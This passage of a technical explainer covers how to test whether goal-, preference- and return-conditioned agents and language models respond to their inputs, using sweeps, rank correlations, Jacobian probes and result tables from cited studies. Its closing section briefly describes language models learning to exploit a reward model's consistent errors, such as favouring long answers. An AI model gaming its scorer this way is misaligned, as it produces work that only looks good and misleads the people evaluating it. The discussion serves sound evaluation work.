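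Behavioural cloning uses no value estimates, so only the information term remains. If the information is 0.01 nats, the root-mean-square distance from goal-blind behaviour is at most 0.1, so the goal typically shifts the probability of any action by no more than ten percentage points.

The value term explains why reinforcement learning degrades less, but it also shrinks as the goal gets farther away. With a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.99, wasting one step lowers the discounted return by about 0.009 when the goal is ten steps away and by 0.00007 when it is 500 steps away.

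### The shift from goal to state

The bound concerns the policy that training aims for, averaged over the training goals. It doesn't explain why a network trained on distant goals would also respond less to nearby ones, which still carry plenty of information. Zhou, Dong and Kao therefore computed the trained networks' Jacobian with respect to the goal as a share of the Jacobian with respect to all inputs, using 1,024 random state-goal pairs at each distance.

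As training goals became more distant, the goal's share of the policy's sensitivity fell and the current state's share rose. This happened at every distance measured, including the shortest, and in both cloned and reinforcement-learning policies. In the cloned policies, sensitivity to the goal collapsed. Mixing in unrelated goals had a similar effect, which supports the information-based explanation, because unrelated goals carry no information about the recorded action, however near they are. The shares depend on the units of both inputs, but comparing them across policies for the same task is reasonable because those policies take the same inputs.

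### Copying a teacher's Jacobians

The researchers then tried to reverse the shift. They started from SAW, an existing method that trains a teacher policy on nearby goals only and a student policy on distant ones. The student learns to act towards a distant goal as the teacher acts towards a subgoal on the way. The researchers added Sobolev bootstrapping, which also penalises the squared difference between the two policies' Jacobians with respect to the state. The student then learns which parts of the scene should affect its action, as well as what the action should be. The researchers didn't match the goal Jacobians, because the teacher and student receive different goals.

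The method was tested in 16 environments, where a point, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid crosses a maze, or a robot arm handles objects. The table gives success rates in per cent without the oracle planner, with the best result among five other methods in the third column.

| Environment | Behavioural cloning | Best of five others | SAW | SAW with copied Jacobians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze, medium | 9 | 82 | 97 | 96 |
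| Point maze, large | 29 | 86 | 85 | 83 |
| Point maze, giant | 1 | 68 | 68 | 73 |
| Ant maze, medium | 29 | 96 | 97 | 97 |
| Ant maze, large | 24 | 91 | 90 | 93 |
| Ant maze, giant | 0 | 65 | 73 | 87 |
| Humanoid maze, medium | 8 | 89 | 88 | 90 |
| Humanoid maze, large | 1 | 49 | 46 | 57 |
| Humanoid maze, giant | 0 | 12 | 35 | 39 |
| One cube | 6 | 68 | 72 | 86 |
| Two cubes | 1 | 40 | 40 | 57 |
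| Three cubes | 1 | 4 | 4 | 30 |
| Four cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Scene with mixed objects | 5 | 51 | 63 | 74 |
| Button puzzle, 3 × 3 | 2 | 95 | 9 | 15 |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 4 | 0 | 26 | 26 | 41 |

Copying the Jacobians raised SAW's average from 56 to 64 per cent. The largest gain was on the three-cube task, which has many merging paths. The four-cube task remained almost impossible. Another method reached 95 per cent on the smaller puzzle, so the student's failure there must have a further cause.

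The student's sensitivity to the goal also rose, although the training term involves only the state. In one three-cube run, the ordinary SAW policy was sensitive to all three cubes at once and failed at the first. The policy with copied Jacobians was sensitive mainly to the cube it was handling at each stage, and it finished the task. The same difference in sensitivity appeared when the researchers fed both policies the states from a perfect scripted run, so it wasn't just a result of one policy performing better.

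It is unclear whether greater sensitivity to the goal causes the improvement. Simply penalising large state Jacobians helped little, raising success on three cubes from 4 to 5 per cent at best, so it matters which sensitivities the student has, not just how large they are. But a teacher's Jacobian also gives the student information about how the teacher would act in slightly different states, which could improve the student even if its goal sensitivity did not change.

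Two more checks limit the claim. The teacher was a smaller network than the student. When the two were the same size, the result for the giant ant maze dropped from 87 to 80 per cent and the result for three cubes stayed at 30 per cent. Adding the same term to a different method, RIS, raised success in the large humanoid maze from 21 to 47 per cent but lowered it from 81 to 59 per cent with one cube. Training on the giant humanoid maze also took longer, at 1.75 hours per million steps instead of 0.46.

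### Changed actions without changed outcomes

Zhou, Dong and Kao caution that a Jacobian describes only small changes around one input and doesn't estimate mutual information. None of the three measures shows whether the changes in action produce any difference a user would notice. *Does Continual Imitation Learning Remain Grounded?* (2026) checked this across combinations of training method and robot task, using instructions that matched no valid goal in the scene. The rank correlation between the change in the action distribution and the robot's persistence with its original goal was 0.26. If larger changes in action meant that robots dropped the original goal, the correlation should have been strongly negative.

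An agent's actions can change in the requested direction without making it more likely to complete the task. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* retrained five robot models on instructions that describe each movement, such as moving left or closing the gripper. Given two opposite corrections, the retrained models moved in the specified directions in about 84 per cent of episodes, compared with about 53 per cent for models retrained on the original instructions (chance is 50). But a correction turned only 12.1 per cent of the retrained models' failed episodes into successes, while trying again with a new random seed did so for 14.4 per cent.

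More varied actions can also make control worse. When Mousa and colleagues gave their divergence term its largest weight, the rank correlation between preference weights and returns fell from 0.80 without the term to 0.48, while hypervolume rose from 0.56 to 0.85.

Two other internal measurements are even weaker evidence. A tester can train a simple classifier to predict the requested target from the network's internal activity, but success shows only that the information is present. Jiang and colleagues could do this for robot policies that kept reaching for the wrong object. Attention scores, which measure how heavily a network weights each part of its input, are no more reliable. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, the model that attended most to corrections, relative to the task instruction, recovered from no more failures when given a correction than when it simply tried again.

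### When a probe is enough

A probe alone can show that an input has no effect. If the action distributions under two inputs are identical in every state the agent can reach, the episodes must also follow the same distribution, so no outcome test could find a difference.

If the action distributions under two inputs are nearly identical, this also limits how much the input can change outcomes. The divergence between whole episodes is the sum of the divergences at each step, averaged over the states that the agent visits under the first input. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any outcome can differ between the two inputs by at most the square root of half that sum. At 0.00001 nats per step, the sum over a 1,000-step episode is 0.01 nats, so the input can change the success rate by at most seven percentage points. At 0.001 nats per step, the sum is 1 nat and the limit is 71 points,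 which rules out very little.

The saved states have to include situations where the agent's response matters. If none of them comes from a street near a school, a divergence of zero doesn't show how the delivery robot responds there. As in any swap test, the inputs also have to call for different behaviour.

Probes are also useful by themselves as quick checks during development. A developer can compute the divergence on the same thousand states after each round of training, and stop to investigate if it falls suddenly. The states with the largest divergence are good starting points for outcome tests on a physical robot, where each run is expensive.

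When the claim is about control, running a probe alongside the outcome tests helps explain a failure. If neither the actions nor the outcomes change, the fault lies in the network or its training. If the actions change a great deal but the outcomes don't, the tester should check whether the environment allows a different result and whether the changes cancel out over the episode.

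## Finding out why the input has no effect

When an agent fails a sweep or a swap, the cause may be its network, its training or its rewards, and sometimes nothing is wrong. Training a few fixed-weight agents for comparison helps to distinguish these cases. Each one trains on a different set of weights and doesn't receive them as input, so it can't fail by ignoring them. Comparing these agents shows how behaviour should change when the weights change. The specialists from earlier sections are fixed-weight agents with all the weight on one objective.

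One check needs no training. Feed the untrained network the same observation with two different sets of weights. A randomly initialised network almost always gives slightly different outputs, so if the outputs match to the last digit, the software is probably not passing the weights to the network. If they differ, the tester can work down this table:

| Test | Observation | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
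| Train a specialist for each objective | One specialist matches or beats the others on every objective | The objectives don't conflict |
| Train fixed-weight agents between the extremes | Behaviour changes only when a weight is very close to 0 or 1 | One reward is much larger than the others |
| Rescale the rewards and train them again | Behaviour still jumps from one extreme to the other | Weighted sums can't select what lies between |
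| Run the preference-conditioned agent at the same weights | The fixed-weight agents differ from one another, but this agent stays the same | Training collapsed, or the network uses the weights poorly |

The comparison agents can be quick to train. De las Heras Molins and colleagues trained an agent in about 4 minutes in the battle game MOBA and 17 minutes in Tetris.

### Objectives that don't conflict

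If one specialist does best on every objective, the agent may be right to behave the same way at every setting, but this comparison is fair only if the specialists have trained for long enough. Ambadkar and colleagues found that objectives often agree early in training, when a simulated robot is still learning to stay upright and move, and conflict more as the agent approaches the Pareto front. Specialists whose training ends too soon may therefore look alike even though the objectives conflict.

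### Rewards of very different sizes

In MOBA, equally weighted objectives have unequal influence because their rewards differ in scale. A death earns −1, a gain of experience 0.00169 and a destroyed tower 4.53. At equal weights, one tower therefore counts as much as about 4.5 deaths or 2,700 gains of experience. For one tower to count the same as one gain of experience, a user would have to weight towers at about 0.0004 and experience at about 0.9996.

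How often each event happens also matters. Let R_d be the range of returns on objective d across the specialists. A rough measure of the objective's influence is

influence of d = w_d R_d / Σ_j w_j R_j

Suppose the choice of behaviour can change a game's result by two towers, five deaths or 1,000 experience points. The ranges are 9.06, 5 and 1.69, respectively. With equal weights, towers have 58 per cent of the influence and experience has 11 per cent. Experience would need more than five times the weight of towers to match their influence.

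This might explain why the tower weight had almost no effect in MOBA. If towers are worth pursuing at nearly any weight above zero, the return on them hardly changes over the rest of the range. But reward size alone is a poor predictor. Experience had the smallest reward in MOBA and the highest rank correlation, 0.737. In Tetris, the rewards were 0.01 for a rotation, 0.02 for a quick drop and up to 1 for clearing lines, yet all three correlations were about 0.7 or higher. To test the explanation, one can vary the tower weight in small steps between 0 and 0.05. If the return rises there and then levels off, reward size is probably the problem.

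The usual remedy is to rescale the objectives during training. Terekhov and Gulcehre (2024), in *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use a technique called PopArt, which keeps a running mean and variance of the returns on each objective. It works on the advantage, which is the amount by which an action turned out better than expected. The program divides each objective's advantage by that objective's standard deviation, σ_d, and only then applies the weights:

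combined advantage = Σ_d w_d A_d / σ_d

The weights now refer to standard deviations instead of raw units. A tester should score the agent on the same scale, or an agent that behaves as trained may appear to favour the wrong objective.

Ambadkar and colleagues point out that the order of these two steps matters. Suppose a developer multiplies an objective's advantages by its weight first, then subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If every episode in the batch has the same weights, the weight cancels out, because 0.2A divided by 0.2σ equals 0.8A divided by 0.8σ. This one-line mistake makes the agent input-blind, since it trains as if all objectives always mattered equally.

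Developers often add fixed reward terms that the preference weights don't control, such as a penalty for jerky movement, and these can also outweigh the preference. If three costs originally counted in full and the developer gives them weights that sum to 1, equal weights shrink each cost to a third while the fixed terms stay the same. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) avoids this by multiplying the weighted costs by the number of objectives. Removing the fixed terms is risky. In demanding conditions, Mousa and colleagues' walking robot fell in 6 per cent of trials with its fixed gait terms and in up to 21.8 per cent with other reward arrangements, which also made it respond less well to preferences.

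### Jumps between extremes

Suppose the delivery robot's returns for speed and safety are (10, 2) when it drives fast, (2, 10) when it drives slowly, and (5.5, 5.5) when it drives moderately. No weights select moderate driving, because it lies in a dent in the front, as an earlier section explained. The best agent drives slowly until the speed weight reaches 0.5, then drives fast. A user who tries only 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 sees fast driving each time, so the setting appears to do nothing.

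Rescaling the rewards changes the weight at which the robot switches between slow and fast driving, but moderate driving still never scores highest. Halving the speed rewards, for example, moves the switch to a weight of 0.67. This shows that the problem isn't reward size. Rank correlation can miss the problem, because a robot that drives only slowly or fast still has a Spearman's rho of about 0.87 over 11 evenly spaced weights. A plot of returns against weights shows the jump clearly.

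Ambadkar and colleagues cite a proof that the set of achievable returns has no dents if policies can act randomly and rewards are discounted. The delivery robot could toss a coin before each trip to choose between driving fast and slowly, which would average (6, 6). Mixing the two speeds fills the dent with a straight line, but a user who wanted moderate driving would still get a fast or a slow robot on every trip. For an agent that maximises a weighted sum, tossing the coin is also worse than picking the better speed, except at a weight of exactly 0.5, where all the mixtures tie.

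In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) simulated a fisherman who can catch fish or gather wood. They trained separate agents with ordinary PPO at nine weights on wood from 0.1 to 0.9, and one objective usually dominated the results. Each agent trained on a single set of weights, so the cause can't be that the agents ignored their input. If an hour of fishing always yields about the same number of fish, and an hour of gathering about the same amount of wood, the trade-off is a straight line, and spending all the time on one activity is best at every weight but one.

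Their method adds a target to the objective, in line with the earlier idea from Yang and colleagues that each preference has its own region of the front. If v is the average reward vector under weights w, training maximises

c₁ × (weighted performance) − c₂ × max(0, MSE(v, w) − φ)

MSE is the mean squared difference between the rewards and the weights, and φ is the gap the method tolerates. At each update, the algorithm chooses c₁ and c₂, which sum to 1, so that the step improves both terms where possible. With this method, a single agent produced results that were on the front and close to the requested proportions of wood and fish.

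The method treats the weights as targets rather than exchange rates, so it penalizes an agent for exceeding them. Suppose an agent could earn (0.8, 0.8) at equal weights. Each reward would be 0.3 above its target of 0.5, for a mean squared difference of 0.09. The penalty would push the agent towards (0.5, 0.5), which is worse on both objectives, and only the first term would counteract it. The rewards also have to be on a scale where the weights make sense as targets.

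To measure control, He and colleagues report Kendall's tau for language models with two objectives. Their method scored a perfect 1.00 on both pairs of objectives. A method that puts the desired rewards in the prompt scored 0.78 and 0.91, and one that blends separately trained models scored 1.00 and 0.96. Models trained separately for five fixed weights also scored 1.00 on both pairs, so the method only matches them in ordering, but it uses one model instead of five. These comparisons are between whole methods, so they don't isolate the effect of the penalty.

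### Collapse to one compromise

If fixed-weight agents behave differently at different weights but the preference-conditioned agent doesn't, the agent hasn't learned a response that the rewards allow. A developer should check which weights the agent was trained on before concluding that the algorithm is at fault. Mousa and colleagues leave out the edges of the range, and *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* replaces some of its randomly drawn weights with equal weights. An agent that rarely trains near the extremes may not respond there. Similarly, a goal-conditioned agent may not respond to its goal if its training goals were too distant.

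Ambadkar and colleagues attribute the problem to when most algorithms apply the weights. In their experiments with simulated robots, the gradients of different objectives (the directions in which training would adjust the network to improve each one) opposed each other in 36 to 53 per cent of training steps. Most methods add up the weighted advantages before doing anything else, so opposing values cancel. For instance, if an action has advantages of 1 and −0.9 and each weight is 0.5, the weighted sum is 0.05, although the weighted sizes add up to 0.95. In the paper's experiments, weighting early removed up to 65 per cent of the total size of the advantages in an update.

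That figure is less worrying than it seems, because training should only slightly encourage an action that helps one objective about as much as it hurts another when the user cares equally about both. The same action has a combined advantage of 0.62 with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and −0.52 with the weights swapped, so training would still teach the agent to act differently under those two preferences despite the cancellation at equal weights.

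The case for late weighting depends on a detail of PPO. Let ρ be an action's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the agent acted. PPO limits each update by clipping this ratio, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2:

clipped objective = min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

PPO clips its objective, so the gradient for a good action becomes zero once the action's probability has risen by more than 20 per cent. Late weighting computes the clipped term separately for each objective and then applies the weights. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that weighting before or after clipping gives the same gradient as long as ρ, the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, stays within the clipping limits.

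Early and late weighting differ when ρ goes outside the limits and the objectives disagree. Suppose ρ is above 1.2 for the action with advantages of 1 and −0.9. Under early weighting, the weighted sum is positive, so PPO stops raising the action's probability. Under late weighting, PPO stops raising it for the first objective, but the second still contributes 0.5 × −0.9 = −0.45 and pushes the probability back down. The paper describes this as saving a valid signal. But the action is still slightly good for this user, so lowering its probability isn't obviously right, and only experiments can justify late weighting.

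The paper's ablations, which each remove or replace one part of the method, provide some evidence. Each cell gives hypervolume, then realised utility (the paper's "expected utility"), in the paper's units and averaged over five seeds.

| Version | Humanoid | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.76, 5.11 | 1.30, 2.47 | 1.91, 3.14 |
| Without the diversity penalty | 2.32, 3.83 | 1.22, 2.42 | 1.86, 3.09 |
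| Normalise, weight, then clip once | 2.67, 4.01 | 1.25, 2.45 | 1.60, 2.75 |
| Early weighting | 1.50, 2.87 | 1.23, 2.38 | 1.53, 2.71 |

The full method scores highest throughout, though the differences on Hopper are small. On Humanoid, which trades speed against energy, early weighting and removing the diversity penalty each produced a front with only one point. The paper states that late clipping brings a much larger gain than normalisation, particularly on Humanoid. But its Humanoid results don't support this, since normalising raised hypervolume by 1.17 and clipping each objective separately raised it by another 1.09. Normalising was also enough to give the front more than one point, which suggests that unequal reward sizes contributed to the collapse.

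Yang and colleagues handle conflicting gradients differently. According to Ambadkar and colleagues, Yang and colleagues' method computes a gradient for each objective and adjusts the combined direction with multi-objective optimisation algorithms, which requires solving an extra optimisation problem at every update. Yang and colleagues also developed a version with a regulariser, an extra training term that ties the result to the requested preference. Their evidence that this improves control is the cosine similarity discussed earlier, measured on tasks with up to six objectives. In Ambadkar and colleagues' comparison, Yang and colleagues' method was one of the three with an ambiguous sparsity of 0.00 on Humanoid. Running both methods through the same sweep and computing a rank correlation for each objective would show which one users can control better.

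### Penalising sameness

The diversity penalty in Ambadkar and colleagues' method compares the agent's action distributions under the current weights w and slightly altered weights w′:

penalty = average of [KL(π(· | s, w) ‖ π(· | s, w′)) − α‖w − w′‖₁]²

The last term adds up the sizes of the changes in the weights. If the weights move from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.55, 0.45), the total change is 0.1, so with α = 1 the penalty is lowest when the divergence is 0.1 nats. For the delivery robot, whose speed has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second, a divergence of 0.1 nats corresponds to a change in mean speed of about 0.13 metres per second. An agent is penalised if it doesn't change its behaviour at all or changes it too much.

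The value of α matters. With α = 0, the formula penalises every difference, and on Humanoid the front collapsed to one point with a hypervolume of 2.50. Hypervolume was 3.71 with α = 0.1, 3.76 with α = 1 and 3.20 with α = 10. Varying the penalty's weight in training over a hundredfold range mattered much less, with hypervolume staying between 3.72 and 3.76.

The formula does not specify the direction of the change. The delivery robot satisfies it equally well by speeding up or slowing down as the safety weight rises. It could even drive at 1.30 metres per second at a weight of 0.50, 1.43 at 0.55 and 1.30 again at 0.60, because the penalty compares only neighbouring weights. The correct direction must come from the rewards, and a penalty that is too strong can outweigh them. This may have happened to Mousa and colleagues, whose strongest diversity term raised hypervolume while the rank correlation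 between weights and returns fell.

Different actions don't guarantee different results. The early-weighting version on Humanoid produced only one point on the front, even with the diversity penalty switched on.

Ambadkar and colleagues judge their method by hypervolume, realised utility and sparsity. Because realised utility also rises with general skill, the improvement from 3.83 to 5.11 on Humanoid could mean that the agents respond better to the preference input, walk better, or both. Testing the already trained agents across a range of preference inputs would help to separate these effects.

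### How the weights enter the network

The simplest design appends the preference weights to the observation, as de las Heras Molins and colleagues do. The weights can then be a very small part of the input. In the Humanoid task, the input has 348 observation values and two weights. If the observation values each have a variance of 1 and the weights are uniformly random, the weights account for only about 0.05 per cent of the variation reaching the first layer of an untrained network. Training can increase their influence, but only if using them improves the training objective.

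*End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) compared two ways of giving a self-driving network commands such as "turn left". One supplied the command as an ordinary input alongside the camera image. The other used the command to select a branch of the network, so that one branch could specialise in left turns and another in following the lane. *Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning and Command Augmentation* (2019) describes the branched design as effectively a separate network for each command, built on shared layers that process the image. A network can easily neglect an ordinary input, but in the branched design the command determines which layers run. However, every command needs its own branch, which is impossible for preference weights because there are infinitely many combinations.

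Terekhov and Gulcehre tested three designs that work with continuous weights. The multi-body network has a separate first layer for each objective and averages their outputs using the weights. The merge network processes the weights and the state separately, then multiplies the results. The third design uses a hypernetwork, a second network that takes the weights and produces the parameters of the policy's last layer. They had also tried averaging at the output, with a separate final layer for each objective, but found this too limited. The table shows hypervolume over five seeds on Minecart, where a cart collects two kinds of ore and uses fuel, and on Reacher, where a robot arm has four targets.

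| Design | Minecart | Reacher (× 10⁷) |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-body | 132.7 ± 11.3 | 2.64 ± 0.87 |
| Hypernetwork | 97.9 ± 16.5 | 2.45 ± 0.91 |
| Merge | 84.2 ± 14.1 | 3.33 ± 0.17 |

The merge network was worst on Minecart and best on Reacher, so the results don't support a general ranking. They also don't show which design gives users the most control, since the paper reports only hypervolume and realised utility. The comparison leaves out plain appending, as well as attention, which lets a network vary how much it uses each part of its input.

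None of the three designs guarantees that the agent will respond to the preference weights. If the multi-body network's first layers all learn the same parameters, their weighted average is the same for all preference weights. A merge network or a hypernetwork can also learn to produce the same output for all preference weights.

Later work has mostly let the preference control more of the network. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a hypernetwork to generate a policy for each preference, arguing that one shared network may not produce personalised solutions. However, generating separate policies does not guarantee control. In the simulated-city benchmark described earlier, a method of the same name had the highest hypervolume on one problem but a rank correlation of only about 0.29. *Preference-Driven Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization with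 Conditional Computation* (2025) uses conditional computation, in which different inputs activate different parts of a network, and notes that how much capacity to add, and where, is an open question. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (October 2026) still just appends the weights to the observation and changes nothing else in the network.

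A developer can check whether the design is at fault by training the preference-conditioned network to imitate the fixed-weight agents. The network receives each agent's preference weights and the states that agent visited, and learns to reproduce its actions. The test should then use the same states for every set of weights, because otherwise the network could identify each agent from the states alone. If the network learns to switch between the agents' behaviours, it can respond to the weights, and the problem lies in the reinforcement learning. If it can't, even with plenty of data, a larger network or a different way of feeding in the weights is worth trying first.

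## Applying the tests to target returns and to language models

Agents can also be conditioned on a target return, the total reward that the user wants them to collect. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, suggest using a target return to set the skill of a computer opponent, so that beginners and experts both get a fair game. Some language models take weights over the qualities of their answers, such as helpfulness and humour. A sweep and a rank correlation work for both, but each kind of model also needs measurements that the earlier tests don't include.

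### A command with a scale

Target-return agents usually learn by imitating recorded episodes. For each recorded step, the program calculates the return-to-go, the total reward collected from that step to the end of the episode. The network learns to predict the recorded action from the state and the return-to-go. After training, the user enters a target return, and the program subtracts each reward the agent collects. If the target is 80 and the agent has collected 30, the input is now 50. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* was an early version in 2019, and Decision Transformer popularised the approach in 2021, according to *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026). Decision Transformer uses a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

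The target return and the achieved return have the same units, so a tester can measure how far apart they are as well as whether they rise together. Testers usually plot the achieved return against the target. The points lie on the diagonal if the agent hits every target, and on a horizontal line if it ignores the target.

Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, give a small example from a simulated maze:

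| Target | Achieved return | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37.80 | 27.80 |
| 40 | 46.85 | 6.85 |
| 80 | 80.16 | 0.16 |

The rank correlation is 1, but the agent overshoots the lowest target by almost 28. Its mean absolute error is 11.6. An agent that earned 40 for every target would have a mean absolute error of 23.3, the lowest possible for an agent with one fixed result.

The lowest target, a return of 10, may have been impossible to hit. The reward at each of the 300 steps is e^(−d), where d is the distance to the goal, so a return that low requires the agent to stay about 3.4 units away on average. A small maze may have no point that far from the goal. Before counting a miss as a fault, the tester should find out what range of returns the environment allows.

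If the results rise steadily with the target, the user can correct for the error by adjusting the target, which wouldn't help if the agent ignored its input. Interpolating between the last two rows suggests that a user who wants 60 should enter about 56.

Tanaka and colleagues define the error between the target and the actual return for each episode, while other researchers average the returns at each target first. An agent that earns 0 or 100 with equal probability averages 50, so its error at a target of 50 is zero under the second method, even though it misses by 50 in every episode.

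### Whether agents reach their targets

Tanaka and colleagues found that Decision Transformer assigned low attention scores to the return-to-go when it controlled a simulated four-legged "ant". Attention scores are weak evidence, but the agent's behaviour also suggested that the return-to-go had little influence. Whatever the target, the return-to-go fell in a nearly straight line and ended far below zero, because the agent kept collecting reward after it had reached the target.

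Their own network, RADT, processes the returns-to-go separately from the states and actions, then combines them in a way that makes the returns hard to ignore. They tested seven evenly spaced targets, from near the bottom to near the top of the returns in the training data, and rescaled them to run from 0 to 100. On one ant dataset, the mean absolute error was 23.2 for Decision Transformer and 3.5 for RADT. Over 12 combinations of robot and dataset, RADT's error was about 45 per cent lower.

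An agent that ignored its target and always earned a middling return of 50 would have an error of 28.6 on these seven targets. On one dataset for the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, RADT's error was 36.3 and the three older methods did no better. All four therefore followed their targets less closely than the agent that ignored them.

Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, ran a finer sweep on three simulated robots with three datasets each. They set targets from 0 to 100 on the benchmark's normalised scale, averaged 30 runs at each target, and measured the root-mean-square error. The table shows their results averaged over the nine datasets. The best-score column uses the ordinary test, in which the agent tries to earn as much as possible.

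| Model | Average best score | Average error against target |
|---|---|---|
| Q-Align DT | 95.2 | 9.0 |
| QCS | 90.3 | 32.8 |
| QT | 89.8 | 34.2 |
| Decision ConvFormer | 82.2 | 17.9 |
| Decision Transformer | 76.2 | 21.4 |

QCS and QT have the second- and third-highest scores but follow their targets worst. Both train the network towards the actions with the highest estimated value, whatever the target, so they tend to earn a high return even when the user asks for a low one. An agent that ignored the target and always scored 50 would have an error of 28.9, which is lower than either method's error.

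Q-Align DT, Yang and Zhang's own model, also uses value estimates, but to penalise the network when a higher target leads to an action with a lower estimated value. One of their ablations shows that the ordinary score is a poor measure of control. Removing a convolution layer barely changed the best score on the medium-quality datasets, from 87.7 to 87.2, but raised the error against the target from 9.2 to 14.2.

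A single error figure can also mislead because it mixes targets the agent could reach with targets it couldn't. On the half-cheetah's medium dataset, Decision Transformer's best score was 42.6 and its error was 29.2. An agent that always scored 42.6 would have an error of 29.8. An agent that hit every target up to 42.6 exactly, and scored 42.6 on all higher targets, would still have an error of 25.1. Perfect control within that range therefore lowers the error by less than five points compared with no control. Q-Align DT's best score on the same dataset was 65.3 and its error was 12.4. Perfect control up to 65.3 would still give an error of 11.8, so almost all of Q-Align DT's error could come from targets it couldn't reach. Reporting the error separately for reachable targets avoids this problem.

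### Targets beyond the training data

The two studies may disagree about RADT because they used different targets. On the half-cheetah's medium-replay dataset, Tanaka and colleagues found that RADT followed its targets better than Decision Transformer, with an error of 1.8 compared with 7.2. Yang and Zhang found the reverse, with an error of 50.2 for RADT and 30.9 for Decision Transformer. Tanaka and colleagues kept their targets within the range of returns in the training data, while Yang and Zhang set targets up to 100 for models whose best scores were around 40. If RADT had matched every target up to its best score and stayed at that score for higher targets, its error would have been about 26. It did much worse than that, perhaps because its behaviour broke down at unfamiliar targets.

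Through imitation, the network learns which actions accompanied the returns in the recordings, but not what to do for a return that nobody achieved. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls such a target an extrapolation request and notes that the training objective does not constrain the agent's response. The network may repeat its best behaviour or act erratically.

A theorem from 2022, which Yang and Zhang restate, shows how the guarantee disappears. It covers an agent trained on unlimited data:

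target − average achieved return ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H²

Here H is the number of steps, ε limits the chance that a step turns out differently from usual, and at least a share α of the recorded episodes from every starting state earned the target. Suppose an episode has 10 steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and ε is 0.001. If half the recorded episodes earned the target, the shortfall is at most 0.4. If one in a hundred did, the limit is 10.2, which is more than the highest possible return and so guarantees nothing. If none did, α is zero and there is no limit. The inequality covers only shortfalls, so it would not rule out the overshooting that Tanaka and colleagues saw in the ant.

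*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related result for agents that receive one target for reward and another for cost. When the recordings contain few episodes that were both safe and rewarding, an agent asked for both may exceed its cost limit.

Even a target return that appears in the data can be a bad request if achieving it took luck. Suppose half the recordings show a safe action that always earns 5, and half show a gamble that earns 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Every recorded return of 10 came from the gamble, so an agent asked for 10 will gamble and earn 1 on average, while an agent asked for 5 will take the safe action and earn 5.

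Pei and colleagues tested coverage by removing the best episodes from the training data and requesting returns in the gap. Their agent, Doctor, proposes several actions for slightly different targets and takes the one whose estimated value is closest to the user's target. Its returns were closer to the requested ones than Decision Transformer's were. When the target was above anything left in the data, Doctor tended to take the best action it had proposed, which is sensible when the target can't be reached. In a separate test on the half-cheetah, the selection step cut the mean absolute error from 26.2 to 16.2.

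### Language models with preference weights

For a language model, one prompt and its answer make up an episode. A separate reward model, a network trained on people's comparisons of answers, scores the answer on each quality. The average scores over many prompts replace the return vector, and the tester should use the same prompts at every setting.

Multi-Objective Control, a method that He and colleagues published in April 2026, puts a label and a weight for each quality in the prompt as text, before the user's question. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 11 weight settings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. One version traded helpfulness against humour, and another traded it against harmlessness.

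As an earlier section reported, both versions had a perfect Kendall's tau, as did separate models trained for fixed weights. The new method also had the highest hypervolume:

| Method | How the user's weights take effect | Humour and helpfulness | Harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Objective Control | Weights in the prompt | 14.18 | 10.22 |
| RiC | Desired rewards in the prompt | 6.69 | 9.26 |
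| MORLHF | A separate model for each setting | 6.77 | 9.05 |
| Rewarded Soups | A blend of separately trained models | 6.10 | 8.91 |

MORLHF had only five settings and the others had 11, which puts it at a disadvantage on hypervolume.

The tau figures measure the balance between two qualities, not each quality separately. He and colleagues plotted the two average scores as a point, measured its angle from a fixed reference point at (−2, −2), and checked whether the angles rose in the same order as the weights. If raising the humour weight moves the scores for humour and helpfulness from (0, 2) to (−0.2, 0.4), both scores fall, but helpfulness falls further. The angle therefore still moves towards humour, and tau counts the change as correct. A separate correlation for each quality would show that the humour score fell as its weight rose.

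The researchers did calculate separate correlations for a model trained on all three qualities. Tau was 0.83 for harmlessness, 0.51 for helpfulness and 0.65 for humour, compared with 0.23, 0.34 and 0.43 for RiC. These values are much lower than 1, but they aren't directly comparable with the two-quality results, because the measure is stricter and, with three weights, even a perfect model's score on one quality can fall as that quality's weight rises.

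They also tested weights that the models had not seen in training, in four random groups for each pair of qualities. Tau was 1.00 in all eight tests, while RiC's tau ranged from 0.6 to 1.00. This is good evidence that the models did not simply memorise 11 settings, but the test is mild because every new weight was within 0.05 of one used in training.

An ablation on another model, Qwen2.5, tested the two parts of the training objective separately: ordinary reward maximisation and a penalty that ties the rewards to the weights. With both parts, tau was 0.96 and hypervolume was 10.9. Without the penalty, they fell to 0.56 and 6.3. With the penalty alone, they were 0.02 and 1.9. The penalty therefore greatly improves control, but only when combined with reward maximisation.

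### Errors in the scorer

A game's reward is correct by definition, whereas a reward model only estimates what people would think of a response. Averaging over more prompts reduces the reward model's random errors but not its consistent ones, such as giving long answers higher scores. Training can make consistent errors worse, because the language model learns whatever raises the score. If the tester then uses the same reward model, responses that exploit these errors look like successes.

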